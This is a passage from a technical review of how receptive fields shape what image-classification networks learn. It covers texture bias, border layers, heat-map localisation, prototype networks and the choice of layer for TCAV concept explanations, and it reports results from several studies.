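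The receptive field did limit the BagNets. Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, they reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0% with 9-pixel patches, 29.3% with 17-pixel patches and 48.9% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. BagNet-33 trailed ResNet-50 by 30 percentage points on this dataset, but by only 6.5 on ordinary ImageNet. Small patches are nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs because they contain so much local evidence.

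### Objections to the texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed images favour texture. The method that transfers a texture also transfers colour and pieces of outline, and it spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence therefore receives more evidence for the texture class. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows images in which the supposed texture contains outlines. According to Farahat and colleagues, another team found that removing the background considerably reduced the texture bias.

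The human participants may have had the opposite bias. They answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which could have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words and weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, instead of making two cues compete. They weakened shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving strong edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

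| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older type of ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. They found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

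These results are compatible with the success of BagNets. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window placed at random has only about a 2% chance of lying entirely within one piece. With a 3×3 grid, whose pieces are about 75 pixels wide, the chance is about 33%. A classifier that looked only at patches of this size, and ignored their arrangement, would lose most of its intact patches in going from the 3×3 grid to the 6×6 grid. The drop from 83.2% to 27.6% shows that the network depends on intact local structure, but not that it uses the arrangement of larger parts. Some of the drop may also come from the artificial edges between the pieces, as the researchers acknowledge.

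Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture or shape. Geirhos et al. count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert et al. count the outline of a small part as local shape. Farahat et al. prefer to distinguish local from global features, since a dog's nose is a local feature whether it is called texture or shape. The studies largely agree that ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on local features, and that how heavily depends in large part on their training. The evidence is weaker for the claim that convolutional networks have an unavoidable texture bias.

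### The whole image from the first layer

The four vision transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled also progressed from colours in early layers to objects in later ones, even though no small receptive field restricts a transformer's early layers to simple concepts.

Each of these transformers has 12 blocks, and the researchers analysed the 310 to 330 units per block with the best-fitting labels. The early blocks had fewer than 100 different labels, and the late blocks had about twice as many. In one network, 19 units in the first block were labelled "green". A model trained on human judgements also rated the complexity of the images that most excited each unit. Complexity rose from block to block in three of the four networks. In the fourth, DINOv2, it peaked in the middle, fell slightly and rose again at the end.

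One of the four networks learned from class labels and one from captions. The other two, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of images, learned without either. All four showed broadly the same order, so the order does not require a narrow receptive field or training on class labels. This supports the researchers' view that complex concepts take several nonlinear steps to compute.

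The comparison can't show that the receptive field is unimportant in convolutional networks, because the same order can have different causes in different architectures. The experiment also didn't measure how far apart the pixels affecting each unit were, so the early units may have been local in practice. A network that can use the whole image also doesn't necessarily rely more on global shape. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, the standard vision transformer did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training.

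### Receptive fields larger than the image

A third kind of experiment uses images so small that the receptive field soon covers them completely. Later layers then add computation but no new pixels. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, predicted that such layers would no longer improve the classification. They call the first layer whose input already has a receptive field wider than the image the border layer. For layer $l$ and an image $i$ pixels wide, the condition is

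$$r_{l-1} > i$$

VGG16 on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 is a simple case. The table lists the receptive field of each layer's input, counting any pooling step just before the layer.

| Convolution | Field of its input (pixels) | Wider than 32? |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 16 | no |
| 6th | 24 | no |
| 7th | 32 | no |
| 8th | 44 | yes |
| 9th | 60 | yes |

The seventh convolution widens the receptive field from 32 to 40 pixels and the pooling step after it widens it to 44, so the eighth convolution is the border layer. Richter and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the image's class. The probes' accuracy rose until about the border layer and then levelled off, although five more convolutions followed. The border layer also predicted where accuracy levelled off in VGG11, VGG13 and VGG19, and again when they trained the VGG networks on a different dataset at the same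 image size. In a VGG19 with dilated filters, which widen the field faster, the border layer and the plateau both moved to earlier layers.

The border layer is easy to calculate before training, and replacing it and all later layers with a simple classifier improved accuracy in every network the researchers tested. They call the removed layers "unproductive" in terms of class-probe accuracy, but these layers may still change their input.

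In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained a separate probe for each position in a layer's feature maps. At VGG16's eighth convolution, where the maps have 4 by 4 positions, probes at the four inner positions were about as accurate as the whole network, while those at the corners did worse. In later layers, the outer probes matched the inner ones. The receptive-field recurrence gives even a corner position at the eighth convolution a theoretical field that covers the entire image, so the corner probes were probably less accurate because pixels near the edge of the field have little influence.

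The plateau doesn't prove that more depth can never help once a network's receptive field covers the whole image. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and seven convolutions may be enough to distinguish them. The last three convolutions of VGG16 also work on a grid of 2 by 2 positions, where five of the nine inputs to each 3×3 filter are padding. But the number of layers alone doesn't easily explain how the plateau moves with the growth of the receptive field.

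### The size of the object

The same layer can contribute a lot or very little depending on the size of the image. Richter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 pixels and enlarged to 224 and 1,024 pixels. Enlarging an image adds no information, yet accuracy was 84.64% at 32 pixels, 92.79% at 224 and 86.77% at 1,024. Probe accuracy hardly improved over the last third of the layers at 32 pixels, or over the first half at 1,024.

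A layer halfway through the network has the same depth in all three cases, and the same theoretical receptive field, which the recurrence puts at 99 pixels wide. That field covers the whole image at the original size, but a width of only about 14 original pixels in the 224-pixel version and about 3 in the 1,024-pixel version. The layer's contribution depends on how much of the picture its field covers, even though its depth stays the same. This is direct evidence that the receptive field matters, although enlarging the image also smooths it, which leaves less for early filters to detect.

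The number of layers over which probe accuracy improves depends on the size of the object, not the size of the image. The researchers also placed the original 32-pixel pictures at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. Accuracy levelled off much as it did without the canvas, whereas enlarging the pictures themselves to 160 pixels spread the improvement over more layers.

### Why residual networks keep improving

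A ResNet-18 without residual connections stopped improving at its border layer, but the normal version kept improving well beyond it. This still fits the rule because residual connections let some information bypass the early blocks, so a late layer can still receive features with small receptive fields and combine them for the first time.

Richter and colleagues calculated the border from the narrowest path to each layer. They tested this in networks with a 3×3 path and a 7×7 path side by side. The border for the narrowest path predicted the plateau, as it also did in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, while the border for the widest path had no visible effect on the probe results. A network apparently doesn't combine all the information within its receptive field as early as it could.

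This helps to explain results on ordinary photographs. In the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, the error kept falling through the last stage, although the receptive field of the widest path exceeds the usual 224-pixel image before that stage. The narrowest path skips every earlier block and passes through only one 3×3 filter in the current block, so even in the last stage its receptive field is 11 + 2 × 32 = 75 pixels. Measured by the narrowest path, the network has no border layer on such images, and all its layers can contribute.

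Residual connections don't remove the effect of a poor match between network and image. On 32-pixel images, ResNet-18 reached 84.61% accuracy with them and 79.05% without. Removing two early downsampling steps, which made the receptive fields about a quarter as wide, raised accuracy to 91.95%. The network had the same number of residual blocks, but more of its layers now improved the result.

### What the receptive field rules out

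The receptive field sets a limit that neither training nor depth can overcome. If two images $x$ and $x'$ have identical pixels within the field of unit $k$ at position $p$, then

$$a_k(p; x) = a_k(p; x')$$

A unit with a 33-pixel receptive field can't distinguish a piece of tyre on a car from the same piece lying on the ground, but a classifier that adds up evidence from other positions, as a BagNet does, often can.

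A single unit needs a large enough receptive field to encode a large pattern, but that isn't sufficient. The network also needs enough layers to compute the concept, and the training task has to reward it for doing so. Too few layers precede AlexNet's first pooling layer for it to match BagNet-17's accuracy. Training on Stylized-ImageNet rewarded ResNet-50 for using shape in a way that training on ordinary photographs did not.

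Most of these experiments measured how well networks recognise classes, so they provide only indirect evidence about object parts. A very small receptive field can cover a beak that fits into 33 pixels, but not an 80-pixel wheel. If image size affects probes for parts as it does probes for classes, the layer that best detects the wheels in a photograph should be closer to the output when the photograph is enlarged. It would then be hard to tell from a layer's number which parts the network can detect there without also knowing how large those parts are in the image.

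## Does a position in a deep feature map describe the same place in the image?

To show where a network found something, researchers usually enlarge a deep feature map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. A high value in the map's upper left corner then highlights the upper left corner of the photograph. This assumes that each value depends mainly on the pixels underneath it, which is roughly true in AlexNet. In deeper networks, a value usually depends most on the area around those pixels, but that area is much larger than the highlighted square. In some face recognition networks, the information comes from a different part of the image.

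### From a class score to a heat map

Class activation mapping, the best-known method of this kind, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works on networks that end with global average pooling. As in a BagNet, one can score each position before averaging, which gives a map $M_c$ for class $c$:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(p), \qquad s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{P}\sum_p M_c(p)$$

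$M_c(p)$ measures exactly how much position $p$ adds to the score. Only when we stretch the map over the image do we assume that $p$ describes the matching place in the image.

The grid of positions in a deep feature map is coarse. GoogLeNet's last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, and an 80-pixel wheel spans two and a half squares. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed GoogLeNet's last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, added one convolutional layer and retrained the network. To locate an object, they kept the regions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest one. With five guesses per image, the share of images where no guess had both the right class and the right box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They credit the finer grid, but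 removing layers also narrowed the widest receptive field from 715 to 459 pixels, which may have helped too.

The stretched squares can also be slightly out of place. The formula for a field's leftmost pixel shows that each field in VGG16's last convolutional layer is centred on its 16-pixel square. In torchvision's ResNet-50, the first position's field is centred on the image's top-left pixel, but stretching puts that position's value in the middle of a 32-pixel square. Every value therefore lands half a square too far down and to the right. Network Dissection avoids this error by centring each value on its receptive field.

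### Finding the same point in another photograph

In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) tested whether large receptive fields blur the positions of details. They used a network almost identical to AlexNet and divided photographs into 16-pixel squares, one for each position in a deep layer. For each position, they searched at least a million patches for the vectors of unit responses most similar to its own, then replaced the square with the average of the squares at the centres of those vectors' receptive fields. Tyres replaced tyres and eyes replaced eyes, whereas vectors that described their whole fields evenly would have produced random details from the neighbourhood. In deeper layers, the new eyes differed more from the originals in colour and shape, but they were still in the right place.

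The researchers also used keypoints, which are labelled points such as a cat's nose or left eye. They trained a linear classifier to name a keypoint from the vector at the nearest position in the feature map. The table gives the mean accuracy over 20 kinds of object.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 20% |
| conv2 | 47% |
| conv3 | 54% |
| conv4 | 56% |
| conv5 | 54% |
| SIFT, at its best size | 51% |

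SIFT is a hand-designed description of the edges around a point. The receptive fields of a cat's eye and nose at conv5 mostly overlap, so to tell them apart, the classifier must rely on feature vectors that emphasise the centre of the field or record how the surroundings are arranged around it.

A harder test was to align two objects of the same kind. For each position $p$ in one image, Long and colleagues looked for a displacement $d(p)$ to the matching position in the other by minimising

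$$\sum_p \lVert f_1(p) - f_2(p + d(p)) \rVert + \beta \sum_{(p,q)} \lVert d(p) - d(q) \rVert^2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the response vectors in the two images and $q$ is a neighbour of $p$. The first term rewards similar vectors, and the second keeps neighbouring displacements similar. They then used the displacements to transfer keypoints between images. A transferred keypoint counted as correct if it landed within a given distance of the true one, expressed as a share of the longer side of the object's box.

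| Method | Within 10% | Within 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| conv4 features | 24.9% | 4.1% |
| SIFT | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| Copying without alignment | 19.9% | 2.4% |

Features from a layer with 131-pixel receptive fields therefore worked about as well for alignment as a description designed for local detail. Neither was precise, since three quarters of the keypoints failed even the looser criterion.

In a final test, detectors that scanned conv5 found 42.5% of keypoints, compared with 28.4% for SIFT. Both methods also used a guess based on a similar training image. Each object had been enlarged to 500 pixels, so the 10% tolerance was 50 pixels, or about three conv5 positions. These results support using AlexNet's feature maps to find a part's approximate location, but not to outline a small part.

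### How much lies outside the square

The correspondence tests agree with measurements showing that central pixels have the most influence. But an effective field can be centred on the right place and still be much wider than a grid square. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) fitted a Gaussian to the average influence on VGG16's last feature maps and found a $\sigma$ of 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically, while the grid squares are 16 pixels wide. On the fitted curve, only about 4% of the influence comes from the square directly beneath a position. ResNet-50's squares are twice as wide, and an earlier study measured an effective field that is also twice as wide, so the share is about the same.

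Kim, Koo and colleagues therefore proposed spreading each value over the image as a Gaussian of the measured width:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)\,\exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]$$

Here $(x_i, y_j)$ is the pixel that corresponds to grid position $(i,j)$. Ordinary bilinear enlargement only blends neighbouring grid values, so a high value can't affect pixels more than one grid square away.

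They tested this with three ways to calculate the map. Grad-CAM replaces the class weights with derivatives of the class score, averaged over positions, so it also works on networks without global average pooling. Grad-CAM++ weights these derivatives differently, and Extended-CAM, their own method, keeps a separate derivative for each position. They kept the half of each photograph with the highest map values, masked the rest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A smaller drop means the half they kept contained more of what the network uses.

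| Map | Drop with bilinear enlargement | Drop with Gaussian enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Extended-CAM | 79.2% | 39.9% |

Gaussian enlargement improved two of the maps and made the third worse. The researchers attribute this to the amount of smoothing, because averaging the derivatives over positions already smooths a map. Smooth maps may also do better on this test because they leave large connected pieces of the photograph visible. The test gives some support to the measured width, but it doesn't show that each heat map marks the pixels responsible for the score.

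### Positions that carry their own coordinates

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether a convolutional layer's responses contain information about where in the image they are, even though the layer applies the same filters everywhere. They took a VGG16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, froze each network, combined feature maps from five depths and trained one small convolutional layer on top. This layer had to output the same ramp for every image, with values rising steadily from one side to the other.

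On new photographs, the output's rank correlation with the horizontal ramp was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. It was only 0.01 when the added layer received the pixels directly. On plain white images, the correlation was 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. A white image contains no information about position, so that information must come from the network.

Islam and colleagues trace this position information to zero padding. If a filter adds up three neighbours in a row of white pixels with a value of 1, the result is 3 inside the row but 2 at the end, where one of the inputs is a padded zero. Applying the filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 9, counting from the edge. Each layer carries the difference one position further inwards, until a unit far from the edge can respond to it. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues report that networks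 without padding don't encode position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) adds that the information survives global average pooling because it depends on which channels respond, and averaging doesn't remove that.

The values at the centre of a feature map can be high partly because of their position. In one example from Islam and colleagues, slightly cropping a photograph changed which region a network rated as most noticeable, even though the objects looked the same.

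### Faces and displaced information

Padding could also help a network move information around. A convolutional layer with no clue to position can shift a pattern only by the same amount everywhere. Padding provides such a clue, so a layer could move information down from the top of the image and up from the bottom. These studies did not test whether networks learn to do this, but a recent experiment found displaced information in face recognition networks.

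*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) changed a photograph in small steps to push all the responses at one position in a 7 by 7 feature map towards zero. The pixels that changed most show where the position gets its information. In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some positions depended on a small region such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and background. In a shallow face network, the positions in the top row depended on pixels near the top of the picture, but in two deeper ones, IResNet50 and IResNet101, they depended on the middle of the face.

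This is direct evidence against simply enlarging the map, but it consists of example images, not an average over many photographs. Face networks are also a special case because the next layer has separate weights for each position, so information needn't be stored at the grid position that matches its place in the image. The top of a face picture probably contains less that identifies a person than the middle does, so the top positions in the grid may be more useful if they carry information from elsewhere. Image classifiers with global average pooling treat all positions alike. The bear example shows that their positions can cover wide areas, but not that they are systematically displaced.

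### Prototypes drawn as boxes

Whether feature map positions match places in the image matters especially for part-prototype networks, which explain their classifications by drawing boxes on the image. The first of them, ProtoPNet (2019), compares a photograph with stored examples of parts, called prototypes. It presents each match as "this looks like that", meaning that a patch of the photograph resembles a patch of a training image. A typical version for the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011 has ten prototypes per species, and one of them might be the head of a blue jay.

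A prototype is a vector $q$ with one number for each unit in the last feature maps. If $z_p$ is the vector of responses at position $p$, the prototype's score for an image is

$$g_q = \max_p \log\frac{d_p + 1}{d_p + \eta}, \qquad d_p = \lVert z_p - q \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high if at least one position closely resembles the prototype. The class layer then adds up the scores, with positive weights for a class's own prototypes and negative weights for the others. At one stage of training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the most similar vector from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a position in a real photograph.

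To draw a match, the method enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and puts a box around the highest values. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes the box as enclosing the top 5%, while other researchers use the top 10%. In a 224-pixel image, the top 10% is about 5,000 pixels, the area of a square 71 pixels wide, so even a match for a 20-pixel bill would get a box at least that large. The size of the box depends on this percentage and the shape of the similarity map, but not on the receptive field.

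A position's receptive field is usually far larger than the corresponding place in the image. According to Carmichael and colleagues, most networks used with this method have theoretical fields that cover the entire image at every position. VGG19 has the smallest average field, at about 70% of the image. The position that matches a "blue jay head" prototype can therefore also depend on the wings, the branch or the sky.

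### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much those other pixels matter. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, it should not have changed.

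They tested ProtoPNet and three successors, all built on a ResNet-34. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet measures similarity differently. In the table, "box shift" is 1 minus the IoU between the boxes before and after the change, and "score loss" is the relative drop in the prototype's score.

| Network | Box shift | Score loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
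|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, the best-matching prototype's score fell by almost a quarter, even though its box still contained the same pixels. On average, about 13 more prototypes from other classes then outscored it. On photographs of cars, the score fell by 28.4% and accuracy fell by 10 points.

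A narrower receptive field seems to help. ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% when a VGG16 replaced the ResNet-34, and Sacha and colleagues think VGG16's smaller field is the likely reason. But TesNet's score fell by only 3.4% on the ResNet-34, so the field can't be the only cause. The researchers suspect that TesNet's similarity function explains its smaller loss, since removing TesNet's special training terms hardly changed the result. ProtoPNet's similarity function uses a logarithm, which makes the score very sensitive to $d_p$ when the match is close. If $\eta$ is negligible, increasing $d_p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the score from 4.6 to 2.4.

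The alterations were also designed to do as much damage as possible. They show that pixels outside the box can change the match, but an ordinary change of background might have much less effect.

### Training with masked images

Sacha and colleagues also tried to make the boxes more accurate through training. Their first method passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted area blacked out. A penalty $\lVert s - \bar s \rVert$ keeps the similarity map of the masked image, $\bar s$, close to the original map $s$. This makes training about 40% slower. The second method covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, which adds almost no training time.

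| ProtoPNet on birds | Box shift | Score loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random rectangles | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Rectangles and penalty | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The rectangles alone removed most of the score loss and improved accuracy. But on the cars, the rectangles alone left the score loss at 28.3%, while the combination reduced it to 1.3%. ProtoPool changed little under any version of the training.

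Masked training does not shrink the theoretical receptive field. The network learns to rely less on distant pixels, but a new kind of background could still affect the match. To guarantee that pixels outside the displayed area have no effect, they must lie outside the receptive field.

### Restricting the field

PixPNet, proposed by Carmichael and colleagues, provides this guarantee by comparing prototypes with an earlier layer. An algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of every position, including where the image border cuts it off. To display a match, the method shows the whole receptive field of the best-matching position. To make a heat map, it gives each pixel the highest similarity among all positions whose receptive fields contain it.

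This rectangle is the theoretical field, whereas the Gaussian in Kim, Koo and colleagues' maps represents the effective one. If the theoretical field covers the whole image, the rectangle is correct but doesn't show where a part is, so PixPNet needs a small field. The table shows how much the small field reduces accuracy on the bird photographs.

| Network and last layer used | Average field, share of image | Accuracy |
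|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG19, fourth pooling | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues write that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". Its most accurate versions come close to the 80.2% reported for a ProtoPNet, which had the advantage of photographs cropped to the bird. But those versions have receptive fields that cover more than half of the image, too much to single out a bill or a wing. The VGG13 version has fields 76 pixels wide, a plausible size for a part, and is 6.5 points less accurate than the version with full-image fields. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the networks. A ResNet-18 cut off at a layer with an average field of 15.4%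 of the image reached only 57.2% accuracy, far below the VGG16 with nearly the same field.

The new mapping identifies the relevant pixels better. The researchers started from random noise and restored a photograph's pixels in the order given by the heat map until the prototype's score recovered. With the VGG13 version, this took 13% of the pixels using the new heat map and 84% using the enlarged one. By the researchers' criterion, 66.9% of prototypes consistently matched the same labelled body part with the new mapping, compared with 48.1% with the old one. Adding noise to the image changed the matched parts somewhat more often in versions with small receptive fields than in those with larger ones.

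### Working back from the score to the pixels

A newer alternative avoids the grid without changing the network. Zhang and Günther apply their procedure to the class score, changing the photograph to lower the score and mapping the pixels that change most. They compared this with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When they kept the regions above 30% of each map's maximum, the overlap with the object's box was 46.1% for their method and 38.8% for Grad-CAM. Removing the top 10% of pixels also reduced the network's performance more with their method, but Grad-CAM did slightly better when they removed half the pixels. The procedure takes up to 500 steps per image. It is also based on a method for creating adversarial examples, so the pixels that lower a score most easily may not be the ones that produced it.

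Class activation mapping is still used because it is fast and simple. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, recommends it for a quick first look but warns that it may miss small structures because of its low resolution. The review advises confirming the highlighted areas with a pathologist's annotations or a higher-resolution method such as Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM also enlarges a feature map. If it uses the same layer, its grid is just as coarse and it also assumes that each position in the map describes the same place in the image, so both methods can highlight the same wrong area.

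## Which layer should a concept explanation be read from?

Concept explanations name what a network found in a photograph, whereas heat maps only mark regions. Most concept explanations examine one layer at a time, and the choice of layer can change the answer. In one small network, a standard test indicated that crosses raise a class's score at the fourth layer and lower it at the fifth. A concept's size limits how early it makes sense to look for it, and larger concepts need later layers. Among the layers that are late enough, the evidence favours testing several over relying on one.

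### Scoring a concept's influence on a class

TCAV, the standard test, comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It starts with a CAV $v$, the direction that a linear probe finds for a concept in one layer. Let $h$ be that layer's responses to an image $x$, and $s_c(h)$ the score that the remaining layers compute from them for class $c$. The directional derivative

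$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{s_c(h+\epsilon v)-s_c(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla s_c(h)\cdot v$$

is positive if a tiny step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the step raised the zebra score only slightly in those 90 photographs and lowered it a lot in the other ten, because TCAV uses only the sign of each change.

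Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and her co-authors therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each against a different set of random images. They accept a result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In block 4a of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

To check the TCAV scores against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them. The captions were wrong more often for some networks than for others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy.

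Kim and colleagues also ran the test on every block of GoogLeNet. Stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a racial category that the network associated with ping-pong balls had a stronger influence closer to the output. Probes recognised colours accurately at every depth, but they recognised objects better in later layers. These results suggest reading simple concepts from early layers and complex ones from late layers.

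### Two layers, two answers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the responses $h_1$ of one layer into those of a later one. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(h_1 + v_1) = f(h_1) + v_2$$

A single nonlinearity can prevent this. Suppose $f$ only replaces negative numbers with zero, and $v_1$ is a step of 1. The step raises the output from 2 to 3 when the input is 2, but leaves it at 0 when the input is −3, so no single $v_2$ matches both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation holds for all inputs only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period $v_1$. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

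The distance between the two sides of the equation, measured for stripes in a ResNet-50, stayed above zero even for a $v_2$ optimised to minimise it. It was larger for ordinary stripe CAVs and largest for CAVs trained on random images. The stripe directions in the two layers are therefore related but not interchangeable.

The disagreement about crosses comes from Elements, a dataset of artificial images, each containing four shapes in various colours and textures. The researchers trained a network with six convolutional layers on these images. Probes recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth.

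An invented example shows that both scores can be correct. Suppose a unit's response $c$ is the number of corners in an image, and the next layer has two units, $p = c$ and $q = \max(0, c - 4)$. The network's score for squares is $p - 2q$, which is highest for four corners. The input is a picture of a partly hidden square with three visible corners, and we train CAVs to separate crosses, which have 12 corners, from circles, which have none.

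In the first layer, the CAV points towards more corners, so a small step along it moves the count from 3 towards 4 and raises the score for squares. In the second layer, circles give $(p, q) = (0, 0)$ and crosses give $(12, 8)$, so a CAV from the difference between them is proportional to $(12, 8)$. A small step along it lowers the score, because the change is proportional to $12 - 2 \times 8 = -4$. The effects are opposite because the second CAV also includes a unit that responds only when there are too many corners for a square. Neither result predicts what would happen if someone drew a cross into the picture, because that would change the responses by much more than a small step.

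Nicolson and colleagues similarly suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAVs for "car" in a ResNet-50, the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed whole sections of cars.

Stripes in the same network don't fit the rule that textures belong to early layers. Probes recognised them with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. But TCAV indicated that, among the blocks tested, stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" only in the second-to-last one. A concept may therefore be easy to read in layers where TCAV doesn't detect its influence.

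To measure how common such disagreements are, the researchers counted the layers whose score lies above the average for random CAVs. If $u$ is the share of layers above it, their consistency score is

$$|2(u - 0.5)|$$

The agreement between layers is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all of them and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
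|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs of concept and class at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Most layers usually agree, but an explanation from a single layer has a considerable chance of conflicting with explanations from other layers. The ImageNet figures cover only 16 concepts, six classes and blocks from the last two stages, so they don't show how often early layers disagree with late ones.

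### Scores that mislead in any layer

Agreement between layers doesn't guarantee that a score is about the named concept. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", even though the definition of that class doesn't mention colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it relied on red. The more likely reason for the high score is that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled.

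A CAV also depends on the images the concept is compared with. For a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, the researchers trained CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, using images without visible vessels for comparison. The two CAVs were more similar to each other than to most other CAVs, although their labels have opposite meanings. This similarity disappeared when the researchers used random images for comparison, but the probes were then only 50% to 65% accurate. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could support an explanation.

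A CAV trained on a whole feature map can also depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues arranged each CAV's weights on the layer's grid and calculated the length of the weight vector at each position. When stripes appeared only on the left in the training examples, the large weights were also on the left. CAVs for "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" then had different TCAV scores for "striped triangles on the left", as they should. But even CAVs trained on ordinary photographs of stripes had uneven weights, which evened out only when averaged over many training runs. A pooled probe avoids this problem because it gives each unit the same weight at every position.

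TCAV can only return 1 or 0 at the final convolutional block of a ResNet-50. Only pooling and a weighted sum follow that block, so the derivative of the class score depends on the class weights and not on the image, and a step along the CAV raises the score for all images or for none. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left the block out of their ImageNet tests, but they included it for the melanoma network. There, rulers in the photographs seemed to lower the melanoma score when tested at the final block and to raise it when tested at a block in the third stage. Probe accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two blocks, so it couldn't show which result was right.

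### Methods that find their own concepts

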